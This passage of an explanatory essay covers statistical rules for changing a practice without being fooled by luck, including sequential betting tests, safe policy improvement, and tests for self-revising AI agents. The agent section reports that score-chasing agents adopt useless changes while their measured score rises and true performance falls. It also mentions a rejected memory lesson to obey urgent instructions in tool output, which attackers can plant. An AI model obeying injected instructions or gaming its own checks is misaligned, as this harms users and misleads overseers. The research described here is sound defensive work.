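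A newspaper analysis of the English Premier League, *Sacking your manager is pointless and a result of bad luck*, found that teams averaged 0.8 points a game in the eight games before a manager left and 1.2 in the eight games after. Based on expected goals, they deserved 1.2 points a game in both periods.

The Dutch figures in *Dust in the Wind* are similar. Clubs that replaced their manager during the season won 0.21 points more per match afterwards, but their expected points rose by only 0.05, so their play had hardly changed. Van Ours compared these with seasons in which the same clubs had been about equally disappointing but kept their manager. Results in those seasons improved by 0.38 points per match. The difference between the two gains isn't statistically significant, and with only 31 dismissals in the data, a benefit of about 0.1 points remains possible. The Dutch figures also combine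 wise and unwise dismissals, so they don't contradict Flepp and Franck.

Clubs seem to correct for luck least when they are under pressure. In *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) measured one source of luck by counting injuries to opponents' key players, which a coach can't control. Coaches whose opponents had few of these injuries were more likely to lose their jobs, especially if the club was below its preseason target in the league table. According to van Ours, Dutch boards gave some weight to how well the team had played over the whole season, but for the last three matches they considered only points. A club could reduce this error by agreeing at the start of the season to look at expected goals before dismissing anyone.

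### When the reference class is wrong or missing

Shrinkage depends on the choice of reference class, which can matter more than the data. Three successes at the back gate give an estimate of 64% if the staff compare it with all night raids, which succeed 60% of the time. If they compare it with raids on weakly guarded compounds, which succeed 91% of the time, the estimate will be above 91%, so an officer who wants a particular answer can look for a class that produces it.

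Staff can limit this by choosing the class before they see the results and by reporting the estimate for each reasonable alternative. They can also test the alternatives on old records by hiding some of the results and seeing which class predicts them best. Older cases may come from conditions that no longer hold, so the best class isn't always the largest. A poor choice may still be better than none. *A Reading Guide to Stein's Paradox*, from Skeptric, explains that Stein's method improves estimates on average whatever value the analyst shrinks them toward, and improves them more if that value is close to the truth. This works because the method gives the chosen value less weight when the data lie far from it, a protection the analyst loses by fixing the weight in advance.

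Some events have no reference class. Planners had no earlier cases from which to estimate how often a government cooperates after foreign commandos seize its president. They could, however, have divided the question into parts. Earlier special forces raids are a reasonable guide to the chance of getting helicopters in and out of Caracas, but not to what Venezuela's vice president would do next. Planners had to rely on judgment for that part, and shrinkage can't make a guess as reliable as an estimate based on data. The best they could do was to write the guess down with a wide range, so that no one would later take one good result as proof that they had known the odds.

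Pooling can also hide a method that really is exceptional. Roberto Clemente, one of the 18 baseball players, hit .400 in his first 45 turns at bat, and shrinkage cut his prediction to about .290. He hit .346 over the rest of the season, so the adjusted figure was about as wrong as the raw one. Clemente was already known as an outstanding hitter, and a model that included players' earlier seasons would have pulled his estimate toward a higher average.

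If exceptions are rare but large, analysts can build that into the model. Suppose one method in 20 succeeds 95% of the time and the rest succeed 60% of the time. After three successes in three trials, a method has a 17% chance of being exceptional, and its estimated success rate is 66%. After ten successes in ten trials, the chance is 84% and the estimate is 89%, compared with 72% from the simple formula with T at 0.01. Analysts can recognize a real exception much sooner with this model, but only because they assumed beforehand that such exceptions exist and roughly how good they are.

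Even an accurate average can be a poor basis for a decision. *Dust in the Wind* describes a simple model in which managers' abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a club earns nothing if its manager falls below a threshold, as it might if it dropped out of the league. If the threshold is 0.6, a club whose manager has an ability of 0.55 should replace him, even though the average replacement's ability is only 0.5. The present manager is certain to fall short, while a new one has a 40% chance of reaching the threshold.

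Very large, rare losses cause the opposite problem, because a method with an excellent record can still be a bad choice. Suppose a trading method earns $10,000 in 99 uses out of 100 and loses $2 million in the other, an average loss of about $10,100 per use. A branch that has used it 30 times has a 74% chance of having seen only gains. Pooling the branches' records helps, because 20 branches with 30 uses each would almost certainly have seen at least one loss between them. But the pool has to include any branch that closed after such a loss, or the method will still look safe.

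If the disaster came once in 10,000 uses, there would still be a 94% chance that none of the 20 branches had ever experienced it. No adjustment to their average would reveal the danger. The company would have to estimate the chance and size of the loss separately, from near misses or from how the method works, and limit how much it stakes on any one use.

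## Rules for deciding when to change a practice

An organization that has estimated how well a method works still has to decide whether to use it. Statisticians and AI researchers have developed rules that make organizations less likely to adopt methods that succeeded only by luck, but these rules also delay or reject some real improvements. The rules require frequent trials and fairly stable conditions, so rare decisions call for other precautions.

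### A running bet on the new method

Suppose an army's usual raids succeed 60% of the time, and the staff want to switch to raiding through the back gate only if that succeeds more often. They can keep a score that starts at 1, multiply it by 1.5 after each successful raid through the back gate and by 0.25 after each failed one, and switch if the score reaches 20.

Each success multiplies the score by 1.5 (0.9/0.6), and each failure multiplies it by 0.25 (0.1/0.4). These are the likelihood ratios from the earlier comparison of success rates of 0.9 and 0.6, so the score measures how strongly the raids favour the higher rate. Eight successes in a row are enough, because 1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26. One early failure raises the number of successes required to eleven, and two raise it to fifteen.

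The score behaves like a gambler's money. If the back gate really succeeds 60% of the time, each bet is fair:

0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1

Suppose 1,000 units each start with $1, test a method that succeeds 60% of the time, and stop and adopt it if they reach $20. Fair bets neither make nor lose money on average, so the units' combined total should average $1,000 at the end. If more than 50 units reached $20 on average, those units alone would hold more than $1,000, so the chance of ever adopting such a method is at most 5%. The chance is even smaller if the method succeeds less than 60% of the time, because each bet then loses money on average.

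This result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that he called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example of a gambler who makes fair bets and has at most an even chance of ever doubling his money. The limit covers every moment at which the score might reach 20, so the staff can check the score after each raid and stop when they like. An ordinary 5% significance test loses its guarantee if the staff repeat it after every raid and stop at the first favourable result.

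The true chance of a false adoption in this example is about 4%, below the 5% limit, because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing exactly on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to use this kind of gap. Staff who commit to a maximum number of trials can set a threshold below 20 and still keep the chance of a false adoption under 5%.

A method that succeeds 90% of the time needs about 14 raids on average to pass. One that succeeds 75% of the time is also better than the usual method, but it has more than a one-in-three chance of never reaching 20, because each failure cuts the score so much. With gentler multipliers of 1.25 and 0.625, which are also fair at 60%, it would almost certainly pass eventually, after about 60 raids on average. The staff have to choose the multipliers before they start. They also have to leave out the raids that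 gave them the idea, since they chose the method because those raids went well.

### Agents that revise their own instructions

Some AI agents propose changes to their own instructions and keep any change that raises their score on a small set of tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces that rule with a betting test. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks. A separate score rises by 50% when only the new version succeeds, falls by 50% when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. The agent adopts the change if this score reaches 20.

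When no large improvement was available, small Qwen models that kept every higher-scoring version adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these changes did not help when ZayxShawn checked them on other tasks, and the smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. With the betting test, the models adopted fewer than one change per run. But when an improvement worth about 18 points was available, the betting test captured 14 points, while keeping every higher-scoring version captured the full improvement.

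The 5% limit in PACE applies to each proposed change separately, so an agent that tests 100 useless changes could adopt up to five on average. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the share of adopted changes that are harmful. Its method, TRUST, sets one error budget for all the agent's rounds. With a budget of 30% and 30 rounds, the first change needs a score of 100. The required score falls to 50 after one adoption and 33 after two, because each mistake is a smaller share of the changes adopted. A language model then adjusts these thresholds according to how promising each change looks.

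Gao and colleagues compared several rules on three sets of tasks with two models. The table shows average results across the six combinations. The two SGM rules limit the chance of any false adoption in the whole run.

| Rule | Final gain, in percentage points | Adopted changes that did not help | Real improvements adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 23.6 | 46% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1% | 8% |
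| TRUST | 24.8 | 3% | 14% |
| SGM-H | 2.8 | 0% | Less than 1% |
| SGM-B | 0 | None adopted | 0% |

TRUST greatly reduced the number of useless and harmful changes, but its final gain was only slightly higher than the simple rule's, and the simple rule did better in two of the six combinations. The cautious agents missed most of the real improvements and still gained about as much, probably because a few large improvements produced most of the gain. TRUST's formal guarantee is also much weaker than its results. With these settings, the guarantee is only that, on average, at most 30% of adopted changes will make the agent lose 10 points or more.

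A rule for changing a practice can err by accepting a change that isn't an improvement or by missing an available improvement, and no rule can avoid both errors in every case. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves this for automatic checks in the most general setting. It also shows that an agent's measured score can rise with every accepted change while its true performance falls.

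### Changing only what the records support

An organization can sometimes judge a new policy from old records before trying it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) use a fifth of the records to search for a promising policy and the rest to calculate a lower limit on how well it would perform. They adopt the new policy only if this limit is at least as high as a chosen baseline, usually the current policy's performance. Otherwise, their program returns "No Solution Found" and the current policy stays in place.

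The calculation gives more weight to past episodes in which people happened to do what the new policy recommends. Suppose an army has chosen gates by lot for 50 raids, using the back gate 20% of the time. Eight of the 10 raids through the back gate succeeded, as did 24 of the 40 through the front. A proposed policy would use the back gate 80% of the time. Each back-gate raid then counts four times (0.8/0.2) and each front-gate raid a quarter (0.2/0.8):

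(8 × 4 + 24 × 0.25) / 50 = 0.76

The alternative policy's estimated success rate is 76%, compared with the 64% the army has achieved. But most of the estimate comes from ten raids, and its lower limit at 95% confidence is about 42%. The army should keep its present policy until it has more records.

How much data this takes depends on how the limit is calculated. In a standard simulated driving problem, Thomas and colleagues' strictest method made no change with 50 recorded runs but found improvements with 900. Less strict methods, which rely on approximations, found some with as few as 50. Fewer than 0.6% of cases in that problem led to a wrong adoption, well below the permitted 5%.

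The risk still grows if an organization repeats the procedure. "High Confidence Policy Improvement" put the chance of at least one bad policy over many rounds at no more than twice the error rate for a single round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to the number of rounds times the error rate. For ten rounds at a 5% error rate, the correction raises the limit from 10% to 50%.

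The program in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) changes only the parts of a policy that have enough data behind them, whereas the rules above accept or reject a whole policy. It counts how often the records show each action in each situation. Where the count is below a threshold, it keeps to the old policy, and elsewhere it chooses the action that has worked best. An army with 40 records from dry nights and two from rainy ones could change its practice on dry nights and keep its old practice on rainy ones.

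Laroche and colleagues tested this on a small grid in which an agent must reach the opposite corner and sometimes slips sideways. They generated 100,000 sets of records and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies as well as the average. Ordinary learning produced some disastrous policies even from large sets, because an action that appeared only once or twice could look excellent by luck. With a threshold of 20 records, the cautious method avoided these disasters and still came close to the best possible policy when data were plentiful. In a separate test that started from a bad policy, the method was too cautious when records were few, and ordinary learning did better.

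The threshold of 20 is a practical choice that worked in the experiment, but a formal guarantee needs far more data. The best policy on this grid scores 0.6. To be 95% confident of losing no more than 0.1, an organization would need about eight million records of every action in every square, according to a formula in the paper.

### Keeping rejected options under test

An organization that always follows the best-supported policy collects no new data on the alternatives, which is how the hot stove effect becomes permanent. It can prevent this by reserving a small share of its decisions for options it has rejected.

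Suppose an army makes 50 raids a year, normally through the back gate, and chooses five at random to go through the front. If the front gate is 20 percentage points worse, the test adds an average of one failed raid a year (5 × 0.2). If it is 20 points better, switching the other 45 raids would prevent an average of nine failures a year. Choosing at random also stops commanders from sending only the easy raids through one gate, and it gives each raid a known probability of going through each gate, which Thomas and colleagues' calculation requires.

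Learning from so few trials is slow. If the back gate succeeds 60% of the time and the front 80%, a well-chosen betting test would need about 34 front-gate raids on average, or nearly seven years. Ten armies that shared their results could finish in less than a year. An organization can also run most of the reserved trials in exercises or low-stakes operations, though the results may be a poor guide to dangerous operations.

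Confidence limits can help an organization decide which options are safe enough to try. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) describes a program that uses past records to determine when to deploy a new model and collect new data with it. But an organization that tries only options that its records already show to be low-risk may never learn about the ones it understands least.

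### Testing a lesson before saving it

Better writing instructions can make an AI agent's false lessons rarer, as Nakayashiki found, but some will still get through. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, therefore test each lesson before the agent saves it. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model writes the lesson as a testable claim. It states when the lesson applies, what the agent should do, what effect to expect and which program can check the result.
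2. The software adds the lesson to the agent's memory temporarily and compares the agent's performance with and without it on the same tasks.
3. Eight of the tasks are new cases in which the lesson should help. Another 16 try to break it, for example by resembling the original situation but requiring a different action. A further 16 are tasks the agent could already do.
4. The agent saves the lesson if it raises the average score on the first group by at least three percentage points, fails no more than 5% of the second and lowers the score on the third by no more than one point.
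5. If the lesson helps but applies too widely, the software narrows it once and tests it again. It rejects lessons that still fail.

With 16 tasks in the second group, a limit of 5% means a single failure blocks the lesson. Under one lesson, the agent edited an existing calendar entry whenever a user mentioned rescheduling. This raised the score on the first group by 10.4 points but failed three tasks in the second, including some in which the user wanted a second event. The software limited the lesson to requests to change the time of exactly one matching event, and the narrower version gained 7.6 points and failed none. The software rejected another lesson, which was to act on urgent instructions in a tool's output. That lesson also raised the score, but it failed five tasks because attackers can plant such instructions.

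The agent saved 104 of 380 proposed lessons in one analysis. Another 101 helped enough on the first group but failed the other tests, so an agent that checked only for improvement would have saved nearly twice as many. Removing the 16 challenges raised the share of saved lessons that were harmful from 3.6% to 10.6% and lowered the agent's success rate on a set of web tasks from 39.8% to 37.4%. The agent also stopped using saved lessons that later failed repeatedly. Without that monitoring, such failures rose from 3.1% to 10.6%.

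These comparisons are good evidence that the tests help, but a lesson that passes may still be unsound. Sixteen challenges without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 17%. The first group has only eight tasks. If each were a coin toss, a useless lesson would appear to help in about 40% of comparisons, because one extra success adds 12.5 points. The other groups would stop many of these lessons, but in noisy tasks one unlucky run could also block a good one.

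Testing one lesson takes at least 80 runs, 40 with it and 40 without. This may be practical for an agent that books flights in a simulator. But an army can't repeat a raid 80 times, and no program can reliably check the result of a raid or a merger.

### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

When a comparison is easy to repeat, an organization can run it several times to separate a lesson's effect from luck. Given the variation Ye and colleagues found, running four series of each version instead of one would cut the chance that a useless change looks at least two points better from about 25% to about 8%. Tang and colleagues repeated their tests with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. A typical saved lesson's effect went in the same direction in more than 90% of the repeats, while rejected lessons often switched between helping and hurting.

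Shuffling the tasks helps detect lessons that worked only because easy tasks came first. Developers should use a new random order for each pair of series but give the old and new versions the same order within a pair. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses similar matching, running both versions at the same time on the same tasks with the same seeds.

However, running one task several times still tests only one task. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes an AI judge that wrongly passed four runs, all attempts at the same task. The upper limit on its error rate was 20% when counting runs separately and about 37% when counting tasks. Developers can use more runs to measure more precisely how a lesson performs on the tasks in the test, but they need more tasks to learn whether it will work elsewhere.

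### The cost of caution when the world changes

All these rules can do harm if conditions have changed and the old practice no longer works. Suppose 80 of an army's first 100 raids through the back gate succeeded. The enemy then fortifies it, and the success rate falls to 30%, while the front gate still succeeds 60% of the time. If the staff judge the back gate by its overall success rate, they can expect to make 67 more raids there before that rate falls below 60%. By then they will have had about 20 more failures than if they had switched at once.

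They could react faster by giving old results less weight. One way is exponential forgetting, the learning rule from the earlier example of the hot stove effect. The latest result gets a weight of 1 − k, and each new result reduces the weight of everything before it to a fraction k. The result from m raids ago therefore has a weight of (1 − k)kᵐ. If results are independent and equally noisy, the variance of the estimate is the variance of one result multiplied by the sum of the squared weights, which is (1 − k)/(1 + k). A plain average of n results has 1/n in place of that fraction, so the estimate is as precise as an average of

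(1 + k) / (1 − k)

results, however long the record. The table applies this to the back gate. The third column gives the typical error while the true rate is still 80%, and the fourth shows how many raids after the change it takes for the estimate to fall below 60% on average.

| Fraction kept (k) | Effective number of results | Typical error, in percentage points | Raids needed to notice the change |
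|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 23 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 3 | 51 |

Faster forgetting exposes the fortified gate sooner but worsens the hot stove effect. The best k depends on how often conditions change, which an organization may know only roughly.

Another option is to keep the long record and run a separate alarm. To check whether the back gate still succeeds 80% of the time, the staff can start a score at 1, multiply it by 2.5 after each failure and by 0.625 after each success, reset it to 1 whenever it drops below 1, and switch gates when it reaches 20. Four failures in a row would trigger the alarm. If the success rate had fallen to 30%, the alarm would take about seven raids on average to go off. Without the resets, a long run of successes would leave the score so low that new failures would take too long to raise it to 20. With them, chance alone will eventually set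 off a false alarm, so the other gate has to be safe enough to use.

The evidence also supports the objection when records are short. In simulations in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), when there were 500 or fewer observations, adopting the policy with the best estimate worked better than the cautious rules. With 1,000 or more, the paper's own cautious method did best. Most organizations have far fewer than 500 mergers or raids to learn from.

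It therefore makes little sense to use a 5% error limit for every decision. If a new precaution is cheap and people are dying without it, the staff could lower the threshold from 20 to 5. Four straight successes would then be enough, and up to 20% of worthless methods would pass. An organization that might not survive a large mistake has reason to be stricter, even if that lowers its average result. But keeping the old practice isn't always safer. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the future doesn't resemble the records.

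#### New models within 30 days

Replacing an AI model also changes the conditions. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 required the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, and a presidential memorandum in June reinforced the deadline. The memorandum also called for reliable and controllable systems but assigned no office or funding to ensure this. Kane and Chaudhry argue that hurried testing could defeat the purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified.

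Success with the old model is weak evidence about the new one. If a unit used the new model once a day for 30 days without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. A weekly task would provide only about four trials in that time. Tools that check the model's work may also need new tests, since *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* found that a checker's measured accuracy applies only to the model and settings used in the test.

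The deadline has a reasonable purpose, because a new model may be much better and delay has drawbacks too. Thirty days is enough to run thousands of automated trials on tasks with answers that software can check, but not to learn how the model affects decisions whose results take months to appear. The department could adopt the new model first for the checkable tasks. For the slower decisions, it could keep the old model available and compare both on the same cases.

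### Episodes too rare for any test

A company that makes one large acquisition in ten years can't use these statistical rules on the acquisition itself. It can still write down its forecasts and reasons before it acts. The record should include the estimated chance of success, the main alternative, and the evidence that would show the reasoning was wrong. Reviewers can then judge the decision by what managers knew at the time, without relying on memories altered by the outcome.

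Forecasts about smaller steps also provide more data. Before the acquisition, managers could predict how many customers would leave, when the computer systems would merge and which executives would stay. Forty such forecasts could show whether the managers were badly overconfident, if the forecasts didn't all depend on one event. Accurate forecasts wouldn't prove that the acquisition was wise, but they would be some evidence that the managers understood the business.

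#### Accountability for process and for results

People may not make honest forecasts if their superiors judge them only by results. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people had invested in a product that then did badly. Those who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions were less inclined to keep investing in it than those who expected to be judged on the results. The finding supports judging the process when people might otherwise defend a failing decision, although the participants weren't managing a real company.

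Judging people only by their process also has a drawback. In a ten-month tournament, Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, or both. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but accountability for reasoning led people to share more useful knowledge. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for reasoning, and they shared more useful knowledge than those accountable only for accuracy.

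The tournament produced many results, so luck could even out. An organization could apply the same principle by judging a single merger or raid by how the decision was made, and holding people accountable for accuracy over a long series of forecasts. It would still need to check that its decision process improves those forecasts, because staff can fill in every form without thinking any more carefully.

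#### Reversible changes and expiry dates

A mistake is less expensive if the company can reverse it. Suppose a new system has a 60% chance of earning $10 million a year for ten years and a 40% chance of losing the same amount. If the company can't withdraw, the expected gain is $20 million (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). If it can stop after one bad year, the expected gain is $56 million (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10). The company should be willing to pay up to $36 million for the ability to withdraw, through a shorter contract or by keeping the old system running. That ability is worth less if nobody can tell after a year whether the system is losing money.

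People should also decide in advance what would make them abandon a practice. Simonson and Staw found that setting a minimum target, below which the policy would change, also reduced commitment to a failing investment. A lesson in a manual or an agent's memory file can include a similar condition: "Use the back gate. Stop after two failures in the next five raids, or if the guards change. Review after one year."

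The staff can calculate how often such a condition would lead them to the wrong decision. A method that succeeds 90% of the time has an 8% chance of failing at least twice in five raids, compared with 66% for a method that succeeds 60% of the time. Under this condition, the staff would usually keep the good method and drop the mediocre one. If the unit raids only once a year, the yearly review matters more, because five raids would take longer than most officers stay in their posts.
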